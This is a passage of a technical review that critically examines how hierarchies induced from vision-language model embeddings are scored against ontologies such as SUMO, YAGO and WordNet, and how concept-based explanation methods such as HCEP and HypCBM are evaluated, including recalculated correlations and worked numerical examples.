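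For a real tree, one would shuffle the classes perhaps 1,000 times and report how many shuffled trees score at least as high. A stricter control would shuffle classes only within broad groups, such as animals and vehicles. A model that separates these groups but arranges the animals at random would score higher than the fully shuffled trees, but not higher than those shuffled within groups. For cluster consistency, the nodes also need new names after each shuffle, because the old names describe the old groups.

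Computing time is a minor obstacle. Scoring an ImageNet tree took Schwalbe and colleagues about 20 seconds with SUMO, 80 with OpenCyc and 300 with YAGO. A control of 1,000 shuffles with YAGO would therefore take three and a half days, but it could take less if some of the 300 seconds went into loading the ontology, which is necessary only once. The same control would take about 17 minutes for CIFAR-10 with SUMO.

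### Multiple parents and cycles

The reference ontology also needs cleaning before anyone can measure paths in it. For YAGO, Schwalbe and colleagues left out relations that concern time, place or the database itself. They removed cycles, in which a concept is indirectly its own ancestor, from all three ontologies. Cycles make the lowest common ancestor undefined, and they are a particular problem in large resources based on Wikipedia, such as YAGO.

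A program removes the cycles by following the links downwards and deleting any link that returns to a concept it has already passed through. The result can depend on where the search begins. Suppose A is the parent of B, B of C, and C of A. A search from A deletes the link from C to A and leaves A at the top, while a search from B deletes the link from A to B and leaves A at the bottom. The program deletes a link without checking whether it is mistaken, so a careful comparison would try several starting points and check whether the scores change.

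Concepts with multiple parents are a separate difficulty, though not necessarily an error. In WordNet 3.0, 1,421 of the 82,115 noun synsets have more than one hypernym. "Dog", for example, is both a canine and a domestic animal. The domestic cat is both a feline and a domestic animal, so cat and dog have two lowest common ancestors, "carnivore" and "domestic animal", neither of which includes the other.

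A link can score 0 when a pair has more than one possible common ancestor. Suppose a tree joins cat and dog, which share the ancestors "carnivore" and "domestic animal", and then adds horse. The common ancestor of all three is "placental", which has a path to "carnivore" but not to "domestic animal". The link therefore scores 1 if the program uses "carnivore" as the ancestor of cat and dog, and 0 if it uses "domestic animal". Using the best-scoring ancestor would avoid such accidental zeros.

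WordNet is also inconsistent here, since it lists the horse only as an equine, although horses are domestic animals too. A model that groups all three as domestic animals would get no credit for it. Liang and Davis removed the 73 classes with multiple parents from SUN, a dataset of scenes, which left 324. This gives a clean tree but may exclude the classes that are hard to place.

Counting every link as one step also distorts the scores, because ontologies describe some areas in much more detail than others. If an ontology has six levels between "animal" and "cat" but only two between "vehicle" and "car", the animal half of a correct tree scores lower than the vehicle half. A dataset with more animals would then appear to have a less plausible hierarchy, even if the model arranged both halves perfectly.

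### Biological and visual groupings

Even an ontology without errors records only one kind of similarity. Biologists group dolphins with cows, but in photographs dolphins look more like sharks. A tree that groups dolphins with sharks doesn't match the biological classification, but it may describe their appearance well. Wang (2025) points out that elements of an image can be similar both within and across categories, and that which hierarchy is meaningful often depends on the task and the data.

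A low plausibility score can have different causes. The model may have grouped animals by body shape, which is useful for image search, or by the water behind them, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Comparing the same tree with several references, such as a biological taxonomy, a grouping by shape and a grouping by habitat, each with its own shuffled control, could help. If the habitat grouping fits best, changing the backgrounds of the test images would show whether the model depends on them.

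### Scoring mistakes instead of trees

Older measures of hierarchical error calculate how far the model's wrong answers are from the right ones in a hierarchy made by people. They don't use the induced tree, so clustering and node names don't affect the result.

Mistake severity, the average height of the lowest common ancestor over all wrong answers, is one such measure. In Liang and Davis' experiments, CLIP with its standard templates had a severity of 1.22 on CUB and 5.46 on ImageNet, but the hierarchies have heights of 3 and 13, so both values are about 0.4 of the maximum. Severity should also be compared with a random baseline. Liang and Davis note that many class hierarchies are skewed, with some groups much larger than others, and a random wrong answer is more likely to fall in the correct group if that group is large. In CIFAR-10, which has six animals and four vehicles, a random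 mistake on a cat has a 5 in 9 chance of being another animal, while a random mistake on a truck has a 3 in 9 chance of being another vehicle.

Severity can still measure differences between models that accuracy does not. Liang and Davis compared CLIP with vision transformers, a type of image network, trained only with ImageNet's class labels, and found that the transformers made more mistakes with a severity of 7 or above. This fits the idea that captions teach a model which classes are related, although CLIP also trained on far more images.

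Some answers are correct but vague, such as "mammal" for a cat, and a single distance doesn't distinguish vagueness from error. Snaebjarnarson (2025), in *Taxonomy Aware Evaluation of Vision Language Models*, uses hierarchical precision and recall for this, applied to models that answer in free text. In their usual form, these measures compare the answer and its ancestors with the true class and its ancestors. Precision is the share of the answer's list that is correct, and recall is the share of the true list that the answer covers. If the true list is animal, mammal, cat:

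| Answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| mammal | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| animal | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| dog | 2/3 | 2/3 |

"Mammal" and "dog" have the same recall, but only "dog" contains an error. This scoring would suit the early stopping described in the previous section, because answers too broad to be useful would have low recall.

Another criterion is whether a model's answers agree across levels, as in Tao and colleagues' step-by-step test of BioCLIP. A model that answers each level separately might call a photograph a bird at one level and a salmon at the next, and each answer could look reasonable when scored alone. But consistent answers can be wrong, as with "animal, mammal, dog" for a cat, so consistency and accuracy need separate scores.

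All these measures work only when a model makes mistakes or gives broad answers. The earlier four-animal model makes no mistakes on ordinary test images, so they would miss that it places the horse with the frog. To detect this, one could check whether the second most similar class for each correctly classified horse is another mammal or the frog, and compare the result with that for shuffled labels.

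## What the comparisons with ontologies found

Schwalbe and colleagues built trees from 13 image-text models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and ImageNet, and scored them against SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO. The models were nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, ALIGN and FLAVA. For each dataset, they built one tree per model from images, one from text and one from both, for a total of 156 trees. They concluded that trees built from text fit human ontologies better than trees built from images, and that there is a trade-off between accuracy and plausibility. Their averages partly support the first conclusion but give little support to the second.

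### Which text to use

To choose a source of text for the main experiments, Schwalbe and colleagues compared Llama 3's feature lists, WordNet's names and glosses, and the two combined. Feature lists alone did worst. WordNet alone slightly outperformed the combination, so they used WordNet alone for every dataset except CUB. They published this comparison as plots without a table, and the only deficit they call significant is in zero-shot accuracy. It is therefore unclear how much the choice of text changed the trees.

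Only the feature lists leave out the class name, so this comparison can't separate the effect of using features instead of definitions from the effect of omitting the name. The combined recipe includes the name, and its features can outnumber the WordNet texts, as they did nine to four in the "kitty" example. If the features caused the poor results, the combination should have done badly too, but it came close to WordNet alone. The missing name is a more likely cause. Ambiguity is less likely, since Llama 3 was given the synonyms and the gloss before it wrote its list.

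The comparison also has no condition with the class name alone. It ranks three kinds of enriched text against each other, so it can't show whether WordNet's synonyms and glosses improve a tree. A tree made from prompts with only the class name, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", might score just as well.

Two further details slightly favour WordNet text. Its glosses often name a broader concept, so the text already contains part of the hierarchy. Schwalbe and colleagues also used SUMO scores both to choose the text source and to evaluate the trees, though this effect is probably small because they had only three recipes to choose from.

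CUB's bird classes don't match WordNet entries, so its text had to be produced differently. The resulting text vectors classified images very poorly, with a zero-shot accuracy of only 4.4%. Averages over all four datasets therefore mix these results with results from another kind of text.

### Text against images

Overall, trees made from text scored 0.015 higher on hierarchical consistency than trees made from images, with a standard deviation of 0.032. In a CIFAR-10 tree, which has 18 links, shortening one link from three ontology steps to two raises that link's score from 0.67 to 1 and the tree's average by 0.019, more than the whole difference between text and image trees. An ImageNet tree has 1,998 links, so raising its average by 0.015 would require shortening about 90 links in this way.

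The difference is still statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.002, which is about what one would get from 52 pairs of trees, one for each of the 13 models on each of the four datasets. But these pairs aren't independent, because all the models were given the same classes, most of them are versions of CLIP, and any peculiarity of a dataset affects all 13 at once. The test therefore gives good evidence about these four datasets but much weaker evidence about others.

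The datasets also disagree with each other. These are the zero-shot accuracies in percent and the YAGO scores, averaged over the 13 models:

| Dataset | Images: accuracy | Images: YAGO | Both: accuracy | Both: YAGO | Text: accuracy | Text: YAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9 | 0.708 | 88.6 | 0.709 | 83 | 0.710 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66 | 0.713 | 68 | 0.752 | 56 | 0.757 |
| CUB | 75.4 | 0.871 | 68.5 | 0.910 | 4.4 | 0.824 |
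| ImageNet | 68.5 | 0.775 | 71.4 | 0.797 | 62.7 | 0.795 |

Text does better than images by 0.044 on CIFAR-100 and by 0.019 on ImageNet. The standard deviations between models are at most 0.014, so this advantage is fairly consistent across models. Text and images are practically equal on CIFAR-10, and text is 0.047 worse on CUB.

Results for the other two ontologies are also mixed. With SUMO, text does better than images by 0.052 on CIFAR-100 and by 0.011 on CUB, but images do better by 0.004 on CIFAR-10. With OpenCyc, text does better by 0.020 on CIFAR-10, and images do better by 0.014 on CUB. Schwalbe and colleagues describe the advantage of text as consistent, which overstates these results.

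The reversal on CUB suggests that the text trees' better fit to YAGO on the other datasets might come from WordNet's text rather than from how text encoders arrange concepts in general. On those datasets, the text trees are made from WordNet's text, and YAGO takes its upper levels from WordNet. CUB's text vectors rely on Llama 3's features instead, and the advantage on YAGO disappears. This is only a suspicion, because CUB's classes are also all birds and its text vectors barely identify them. Rebuilding the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet trees from class names alone would test this with little effort.

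The CUB results also show that a high SUMO score can mean little. The text vectors put 95.6% of the images in the wrong class, yet the trees made from them score 0.982, slightly higher than the trees made from images (0.971). Shuffled bird trees might score almost as well.

The failed CUB text also inflates the difference in accuracy. Averaged over the four datasets, zero-shot accuracy is 74% with image vectors and 52% with text vectors. Without CUB, the averages are about 74% and 67%.

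### Two trees from the same model

Measured by edit distance, a model's image tree and text tree resemble each other no more than random trees do, even though CLIP's training brings images and their captions together. Schwalbe and colleagues measured this distance for each model and averaged it over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It ranged from 0.56 for the larger SigLIP model to 0.65 for one of the CLIP models. Random binary trees with 1,000 leaves are about 0.54 apart, and smaller random trees are closer.

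This seems hard to reconcile with the experiments on Hierarchical Angular Separation (HAS). Nguyen and colleagues found violations of 2.95% for trained CLIP's image vectors on ImageNet, compared with 32.9% after shuffling. They also found low violations for its text vectors. Both kinds of vector seem to follow WordNet closely, so their trees should be similar.

Part of the answer lies in the edit distance. Turning one tree into another of the same shape never takes more than renaming every leaf. For n classes, each tree has 2n − 1 nodes, so the normalised distance between two trees of the same shape is at most

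$$\frac{n}{2(2n-1)} \approx 0.25.$$

This holds even if the classes are in completely different places. A distance of 0.6 therefore can't come from misplaced classes alone, and the image and text trees must also differ greatly in shape. Such differences are likely because average linkage often produces long chains. For example, one tree may arrange its dog breeds in a long chain while another splits them evenly, even though both keep the dogs together.

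A fairer baseline would keep the shapes of both trees and shuffle the classes in one of them. If the real pair were much closer than the shuffled pairs, the two trees would share groups despite their different shapes.

The other part of the answer is that HAS asks an easier question. It takes WordNet's hierarchy as given and doesn't ask how the classes are arranged within a group when WordNet has no concept for the subgroups. Clustering has to decide this for every group. Suppose a model's image and text vectors have these similarities, with invented numbers:

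| Pair | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| horse and deer | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| cat and deer | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| dog and horse | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| the other two pairs of animals | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| any animal and truck | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In both columns, the average of the four animals has a similarity of 0.94 to each animal and 0.32 to the truck, and the concept "animal" has no violations. Both trees separate the truck from the animals, but they group the animals differently. The image tree pairs cat with dog and horse with deer, while the text tree pairs cat with deer and dog with horse. As a result, the two trees join a different pair first in every set of three animals.

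This freedom is considerable at ImageNet's size, because most inner nodes of an induced tree have no counterpart in WordNet. A low violation percentage can also still mean many errors among close neighbours. A broader concept with a handful of classes has more than 1,300 off-branch concepts, and 3% of them is about 40. Clustering merges the closest groups first, and one of those 40 may be closer to a class than the class's true sibling is.

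Nguyen and colleagues also ignored the least similar descendants of each concept, whereas a tree places every class in a group, even an unusual one.

*Spectral Stratification of Semantic Abstraction in Vision-Language Models* gives a possible reason why broad groups are more stable than narrow ones. It splits the embeddings into principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. In several models and taxonomies, the leading components carry broad concepts and the later ones carry finer distinctions. Keeping only the leading components preserved coarse retrieval but made fine-grained retrieval worse. The broad distinctions account for more of the variation, so small differences between the image and text vectors should affect them less than they affect the fine distinctions, where most merges take place.

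A model can separate animals from vehicles in both its image and text vectors, yet the trees built from those vectors can have little in common at lower levels. This matters when showing users a text tree, because its lower branches may not describe how the model arranges images.

### Whether accuracy costs plausibility

Across the 156 trees, zero-shot accuracy correlated negatively with the score for each ontology (−0.46 for SUMO, −0.22 for OpenCyc and −0.30 for YAGO). Schwalbe and colleagues interpret this as a consistent trade-off, in which models that are better at telling classes apart usually arrange them into less plausible trees.

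But the 156 trees come from four datasets, and both accuracy and consistency depend heavily on the dataset. These are the averages over all models and leaf vectors:

| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy | SUMO | YAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | 67.5% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| CUB | 49% | 0.98 | 0.87 |

CIFAR-10 has the highest accuracy because it has ten easy classes, and it happens to have the lowest scores. CUB has the lowest accuracy, partly because its text failed, and the highest scores, probably because its birds share a few concepts. Over these four rows, accuracy correlates with the SUMO score at about −0.8 and with the YAGO score at about −0.9. These correlations reflect differences between the datasets, and changing the dataset would not make CLIP's tree more plausible.

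To test for a trade-off, one has to compare models or types of vector on the same datasets. Schwalbe and colleagues remark that a model's accuracy says little about its plausibility, but they don't report correlations for the model averages. Those can be calculated from their tables. Every model contributes the same four datasets and the same three kinds of leaf vector to its average, so differences between datasets cancel out:

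| Correlation of accuracy with | SUMO | OpenCyc | YAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 156 trees (published) | −0.46 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Averages of the 13 models (recalculated) | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| The same without SigLIP 384 (recalculated) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The negative correlations disappear. SigLIP 384, the most accurate model at 80%, also has the highest scores on SUMO (0.887) and YAGO (0.793). The averages rule out a strong trade-off between accuracy and tree quality across models, at least for SUMO and YAGO. But the second row doesn't prove that better models have better trees, because with 13 models a correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be significant, and much of the positive relation depends on SigLIP 384.

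The models hardly differ in plausibility. Their average accuracy ranges from 55% to 80%, but their YAGO scores range only from 0.769 to 0.793. YAGO scores vary even less within a single dataset. For ImageNet trees made from images, the standard deviation between models is 7.7 points for accuracy and 0.006 for YAGO. Even if the two were perfectly correlated, ten more points of accuracy would go with a change of less than 0.01 in the YAGO score. On CIFAR-10, all 13 image trees have the same YAGO score, so there can be no trade-off with accuracy.

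The earlier table of accuracies and YAGO scores also allows a comparison of leaf vectors within each dataset. Using images and text instead of images alone raises both accuracy and the YAGO score on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with accuracy gains of 0.7, 2 and 2.9 points. CUB is the only dataset where a higher YAGO score (0.910 instead of 0.871) comes with lower accuracy, and the added text there was poor.

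Using only text, without the images, lowers accuracy by 6 points on CIFAR-10, 12 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet, while the YAGO score changes by 0.001, 0.005 and −0.002, respectively. These changes in the YAGO score are too small to justify the lost accuracy, so someone who wants a tree that is both accurate and plausible should combine images and text.

The published correlations also depend on which experiments are included. In a version of the analysis with 273 experiments, captioned as excluding CUB, the correlations are −0.37 for SUMO, −0.43 for YAGO and −0.07 for OpenCyc, the last of which isn't significant. This version still pools datasets with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes.

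The evidence for a conflict between plausibility and faithfulness is better, and it comes from the leaf vectors on ImageNet. Adding text to the images raises the YAGO score from 0.775 to 0.797 but lowers the faithfulness ratio from 38% to 34%. With text alone, the score is 0.795 and the ratio is below 6%. On CIFAR-100, however, adding text to the images improves both. The pooled correlations are −0.63 for SUMO, −0.18 for OpenCyc and −0.61 for YAGO, but they have the same problem as before because faithfulness also depends heavily on the dataset. Comparing models doesn't help, since their average faithfulness is always between 50% and 57%.

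A firmer answer would require each model's score and accuracy on each dataset. The published tables average over either the models or the datasets, so they don't show whether the more accurate models have less plausible trees on a single dataset such as ImageNet.

### Moving the vectors towards a chosen tree

If a model's hierarchy doesn't fit an ontology, one can also try changing the embeddings instead of the text. Schwalbe and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 for ALIGN, FLAVA, SigLIP and a large CLIP model. They left the encoders unchanged and learned a transformation that moves each embedding within the same space.

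First they calculated how far apart any two training images should be. For an image x of class C and an image x′ of class C′, with their best settings, the target distance is

$$d_{\text{target}}(x,x') = 2\,d\big(F(x),F(x')\big) + \frac{1}{Z}\,d_{T'}(C,C') - 2\,d\big(e(C),e(C')\big).$$

The first term is the original cosine distance between the two images. The second is the number of steps between their classes in the desired tree T′, rescaled by Z so that the longest path equals the largest distance between two class vectors. The last term subtracts the original distance between the class vectors.

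Suppose that the desired tree puts cat next to truck and far from dog. Let the largest distance between class vectors be 0.70 and the longest path seven steps, so that each step counts as 0.10. The other numbers are invented too:

| Two images | Image distance | Class distance | Steps in the new tree | Target distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat and cat | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| cat and dog | 0.19 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.88 |
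| cat and truck | 0.73 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.26 |

The first and last terms have the same weight, so the original distance between the classes nearly cancels and the tree determines which classes are close. Schwalbe and colleagues describe the last term as preventing classes from collapsing into each other, but in this example it brings cat and truck closer together, because subtracting a large distance makes the target distance smaller. A cat image and a truck image end up only slightly further apart (0.26) than two cat images (0.20). Neighbours in the new tree would then be hard to tell apart, which could by itself lower the accuracy.

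The next step uses UMAP, a method that arranges points to match a set of desired distances. People mostly use it to draw high-dimensional data in two dimensions, but here it keeps the original number of dimensions. It starts from the original embeddings and puts every point back on the unit sphere after each update. This gives new positions only for the 2,500 training images, so a small neural network with two hidden layers learns to predict the new positions of other images from their original embeddings.

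Schwalbe and colleagues tried three kinds of target. In the first, they swapped two randomly chosen classes in the model's own tree, for example car and frog. In the second, the target was the tree from the model's text vectors. The third used the closest valid trees in SUMO, so it is the only one that tests a move towards a human ontology. They compared the distances between classes in the resulting tree with those in the target tree. The table shows the range over the four models on 10,000 test images, with accuracy measured in two ways, using either average image vectors or text vectors for the classes:

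| Target tree | Reduction in distance to the target | Accuracy lost with image class vectors | Accuracy lost with text class vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes swapped | 15% to 41% | 9 to 14 points | 17 to 21 points |
| Tree from text | −6% to 87% | 9 to 13 points | 16 to 23 points |
| Closest SUMO trees | 11% to 29% | 11 to 14 points | 17 to 22 points |

For SUMO, between 71% and 89% of the original distance remained. SigLIP moved the least and FLAVA the most. The CLIP model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 84.2% with image class vectors and from 94.6% to 73.0% with text. Schwalbe and colleagues call the loss moderate, referring to the drop with image class vectors. Someone who uses the model for zero-shot classification, with text for the classes, would see the larger drop.

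The transformation probably harms the text vectors more because it was trained only on images, which lie in a separate region from the texts (the modality gap).

The first row of the table casts doubt on Schwalbe and colleagues' view that the loss is further evidence that agreement with an ontology competes with accuracy. A tree with two classes swapped is usually less plausible than the original, yet moving the vectors towards it reduces accuracy about as much as moving them towards SUMO. If sensible arrangements made classification harder, a senseless one shouldn't reduce accuracy by the same amount. The procedure itself may cause most of the loss, through its target distances or the errors of the small network. One could check this by using the model's own tree as the target, since any accuracy lost then would have nothing to do with ontologies.

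Moving closer to the text tree doesn't necessarily mean moving closer to human ideas either. The transformation worked best for FLAVA, whose distance to the text tree fell by 87%. In the FLAVA example Schwalbe and colleagues illustrate, the new tree matched the text tree completely, but cat had moved away from dog and closer to frog. A biologist would prefer the tree from images in this respect. For SigLIP, the transformation increased the distance to the text tree by 6% and lowered accuracy by 11 points.

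As a simpler alternative, Schwalbe and colleagues replaced the neural network with a linear transformation, which multiplies every embedding by the same matrix. These are the results for the SUMO target:

| Model | Distance reduction: network | Distance reduction: linear | Accuracy lost, image vectors: network | Accuracy lost, image vectors: linear | Accuracy lost, text vectors: network | Accuracy lost, text vectors: linear |
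|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 21% | 11% | 12 | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| CLIP | 27% | 22% | 12 | 9 | 22 | 35 |
| FLAVA | 29% | 19% | 14 | 8 | 22 | 18 |
| SigLIP | 11% | 11% | 11 | 8 | 17 | 27 |

The linear version moves the tree less and keeps more accuracy with image class vectors, so moving the tree further trades off somewhat against accuracy when the target is the same. With text class vectors, the linear version does much worse for every model except FLAVA. The two SigLIP distances are identical for the SUMO and text targets, down to the standard deviation. This suggests a copying error or a tree that came out the same each time, so the distances may be unreliable.

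Even after the move towards SUMO, the edit distance to the target was still about 0.4 for all four models. These results also cover only ten classes. ImageNet has a hundred times as many, and nobody has shown that the method can rearrange them.

Changing only the text encoder may disrupt the model less. When Alper and Averbuch-Elor fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on nested captions, the model represented hierarchy better and kept what it had learned in pretraining. They measured whether broader captions come before narrower ones, not whether a tree agrees with SUMO, so their result doesn't show that the same approach would repair an induced tree. The approach doesn't change the image vectors, so classifiers built on images alone stay as accurate as before.

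## Explaining single images with concepts from a hierarchy

A tree covers every class, but an explanation of one prediction can be much shorter. For a photograph that a model labels as a beagle, it might consist of the concepts animal, dog, beagle and grass. The list should match both the image and the hierarchy, so it can't include "beagle" without "dog". Several methods produce lists that fit the hierarchy, but some do so regardless of what the model has learned, so a consistent explanation isn't necessarily evidence of a consistent model.

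### An image as a sum of a few concepts

Sparse decomposition approximates an image vector x by a weighted sum of a few concept vectors $d_1, \dots, d_k$. The weights $z_i$ should minimise

$$\Big\|x-\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\cdot\#\{i : z_i\neq 0\},$$

where λ is a price for each concept used. Trying every combination would take too long, so a common algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, adds one concept at a time:

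1. Choose the concept whose direction best matches what remains of the image vector (at the start, all of it).
2. Recompute the weights of all the concepts chosen so far.
3. Subtract the weighted sum from the image vector and repeat with the remainder.

In an invented example, the concept vectors are dog = (1, 0, 0), beagle = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and grass = (0, 0, 1), and a photograph is at (0.8, 0.6, 0.5). The photograph's similarity is 0.89 to beagle, 0.72 to dog and 0.45 to grass. The algorithm picks beagle first, which leaves (0, 0, 0.5). Dog has zero similarity to this remainder, so the algorithm picks grass next, and the explanation is "beagle, grass".

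The photograph is still very similar to "dog". The word is missing because "beagle" has already accounted for that part of the vector, and adding a second concept would incur a penalty of λ. The contradiction comes from the method and doesn't show whether the model relates beagles to dogs.

An explanation can also include unrelated concepts. The usual matching rule ignores the sign of the match, so it may select "vehicle" for an image of a cat because the remainder points away from vehicles. "Vehicle" then has a negative weight, but a reader who sees only the concept names wouldn't know that.

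Looking up "beagle" in WordNet and adding its broader terms would fix the first kind of contradiction. Every explanation containing "beagle" would then also contain "dog", even if the model's vectors were random. More elaborate methods therefore need to provide information that this lookup doesn't.

### Searching from broad to narrow concepts

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit* (HCEP), which also contains the measurement of right angles on ImageNet, builds the hierarchy into the search. Nguyen and colleagues average the CLIP vectors of each class's images, then average the classes upwards to obtain the broader concepts. They replace each concept vector with the step from its parent, so an image of a cat should be roughly

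$$x \approx \text{animal} + (\text{mammal}-\text{animal}) + (\text{cat}-\text{mammal}).$$

Using steps avoids the trivial explanation in which "cat" alone accounts for the whole image. The search starts at the top of the hierarchy, and each step is limited to the children of the last concept selected. To recover from early mistakes, HCEP uses beam search, which keeps several paths at once and drops those that leave the largest remainders. It keeps 8 paths on ImageNette (a small subset of ImageNet), 16 on CIFAR-100 and 32 on ImageNet.

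Suppose that the class vectors are bird = (1, 0, 0), fish = (0, 1, 0), car = (0.8, −0.6, 0.5) and truck = (0.8, −0.6, −0.5). The averages are animal = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and vehicle = (0.8, −0.6, 0). A photograph of a bird at (1, 0, 0) gives these remainders:

| Path | Length of the remainder |
|---|---|
| vehicle | 0.60 |
| animal | 0.71 |
| vehicle, car | 0.60 |
| animal, bird | 0 |

A search that keeps only one path picks "vehicle" and can't go back. With two paths, the search still has "animal" after the first round and can extend it to "animal, bird", which fits perfectly.

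The example also shows a weakness in the published algorithm. The step from animal to fish, (−0.5, 0.5, 0), is the exact opposite of the step from animal to bird. Because the matching rule ignores the sign, "animal, fish" fits just as well as "animal, bird", with a weight of −1 on the second step. Such ties occur wherever a concept has exactly two children and its vector is their average. The algorithm as printed doesn't break them, though the public code may.

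Classification accuracy wouldn't reveal the wrong name, because HCEP passes the weights to a linear classifier trained on labelled images. This classifier can learn that a negative weight on "fish" means a bird, so the path may end at one class while the classifier predicts another. As with trees, measuring how often the two agree would test faithfulness directly, but the paper reports only accuracy and concept recovery.

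### What HCEP's results depend on

Nguyen and colleagues measured recovery by precision (the share of chosen concepts that lie on the true path) and recall (the share of the true path that the method found). HCEP had higher precision and recall than the other interpretable methods on CIFAR-100, ImageNette and ImageNet, with similar classification accuracy. When they limited ImageNet to a few images per class, HCEP also had the highest accuracy of these methods. Its improvements in recovery were similar when they replaced CLIP with SigLIP.

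Part of HCEP's advantage over ordinary matching pursuit comes from always returning a path through the hierarchy, since even a random path tends to score higher than randomly chosen concepts. In a binary tree with four levels below the root, a random path has an expected precision of 23%, because it often shares its upper concepts with the true path. Four concepts drawn at random from the 30 in the tree average 13%. The baseline that descends the same hierarchy by choosing the nearest child at each level also returns a path, so it is a fairer comparison. HCEP outperformed it too, so its search does use the image better.

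However, its explanations are guaranteed to follow the hierarchy and to add up to the class vector. In any tree, the steps from the root to a class sum to the class vector because the terms in between cancel. If somebody moved "cat" under "vehicle" and recomputed the averages, the explanation "vehicle, cat" would still follow the hierarchy and reproduce the average cat image exactly.

The HAS experiments include a control that shuffles the classes among the leaves, but the HCEP experiments don't. This control would show whether recovery depends on having the real hierarchy. Recovery probably does depend on it, given the low HAS violations for CLIP's image vectors.

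The hierarchy given to the method also determines which explanations count as correct. ImageNet's hierarchy comes from WordNet, while CIFAR-100's was written by a language model told to use as many levels as it needed. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a poor hierarchy can lead to incorrect explanations. Such errors wouldn't necessarily lower their scores, because a method gets credit for following a mistaken link. For classes with several parents, they score the explanation against the closest valid path. They suggest a softer penalty for leaving the hierarchy, which would allow evidence from the image to override a doubtful link.

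Text is used only afterwards, as an optional label for each step. GPT-5 wrote phrases about the differences between parents and children, and CLIP's text encoder was used to find the ten phrases closest to a given step. For the step from bear to polar bear, these included "Thick white winter fur coat" but also "White cue ball". GPT-5 then summarised the list as "thick matte white fur blending with snow". Its prompt named both animals, so it could have written this from general knowledge. Giving it the ten phrases without the names would help check this. The raw list suggests that the step mostly represents whiteness, which is less specific than the summary.

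### Child and parent concepts in hyperbolic space

A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a list of concepts and predicts the class from these scores alone. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) built one called HypCBM on HyCoCLIP, which places broad concepts near the centre of a curved space and narrow ones further out. They asked GPT-3 for each class's important features, its broader categories and the things usually seen around it. Filtering left 613 concepts for CIFAR-100, 1,935 for the scene dataset SUN397 and 2,950 for ImageNet.

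Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and images of the concept should lie inside it. Let ω be the angle from the cone's axis to its edge, and φ the angle between the axis and the direction from the concept to the image. The activation is

$$a=\max\left(0,\ \eta-\frac{\varphi}{\omega}\right).$$

At η = 1, a concept is active only for images inside its cone; at larger values, it is also active for images somewhat outside it. Broad concepts have shorter vectors and wider cones. With the published constants, the cone's half-angle ω is about 57° for a vector of length 0.30 and 39° for one of length 0.40. At η = 1.4, an image 57° from the axes of both cones activates the broader concept, with an activation of 0.4, but not the narrower one.

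Uyterlinde and colleagues describe these activations as "hierarchically consistent by construction". This would follow if every child's cone lay inside its parent's and η were 1. The learned cones fit together only approximately, though, and the experiments use larger values of η, so consistency remains something to measure. Their test takes all cases in which a child concept is active and calculates how often its parent is active too. It covers 1,503 WordNet pairs for SUN397 and 829 for ImageNet. The comparison uses cosine similarity, with a cutoff that activates as many concepts on average as the cones do:

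| η | SUN397: CLIP, cosine | SUN397: HyCoCLIP, cosine | SUN397: HyCoCLIP, cones | ImageNet: CLIP, cosine | ImageNet: HyCoCLIP, cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

CLIP and HyCoCLIP were trained on the same 20 million image-text pairs. With cosine similarity, HyCoCLIP is less consistent with the concept hierarchy than CLIP, so the encoder alone doesn't explain the improvement. Keeping HyCoCLIP and changing only the activation rule raises consistency from 0.44 to 0.84 at the loosest threshold and more than triples it at the strictest.

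In the main experiments, η was 1.4 for SUN397 and 1.5 for ImageNet, and the parent was missing for 46% and 25% of active children, respectively. The CLIP model that Alper and Averbuch-Elor fine-tuned on nested captions did better at the same thresholds (0.62 and 0.82), using ordinary cosine similarity. It had 20 times as much training data, and the cones outperformed it at η = 1.2. It was also far less accurate when only a few concepts could contribute to the prediction. With five concepts on SUN397, it reached 26.9%, compared with 49.3% for HypCBM.

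The test doesn't control for how often parent concepts are active. If "dog" were active for 60% of all images regardless of their content, it would also be active for about 60% of the images that activate "beagle", by chance. The cone rule makes broad concepts easier to activate, and matching the average number of active concepts doesn't correct for this. One could control for it by pairing each child with an unrelated concept that is active as often as its true parent. Only the difference in how often the true and unrelated pairs are active together would be evidence that the model relates beagles to dogs.

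The cones have a clearer benefit when explanations are short. With ten concepts on ImageNet, they gave 34.6% accuracy, compared with 15.5% for cosine similarity on the same encoder. With no limit on the number of concepts, the difference almost disappeared (58.1% against 57.9%). The cones therefore capture more of the useful information in a few concepts but add little to the total.

### Concepts discovered without a vocabulary

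Both methods start from a given list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns its own concepts, called features, by encoding each image vector as a few active features and reconstructing the vector from them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of sparse autoencoder. Most had 6,144 features and kept only the 64 most active for each input.

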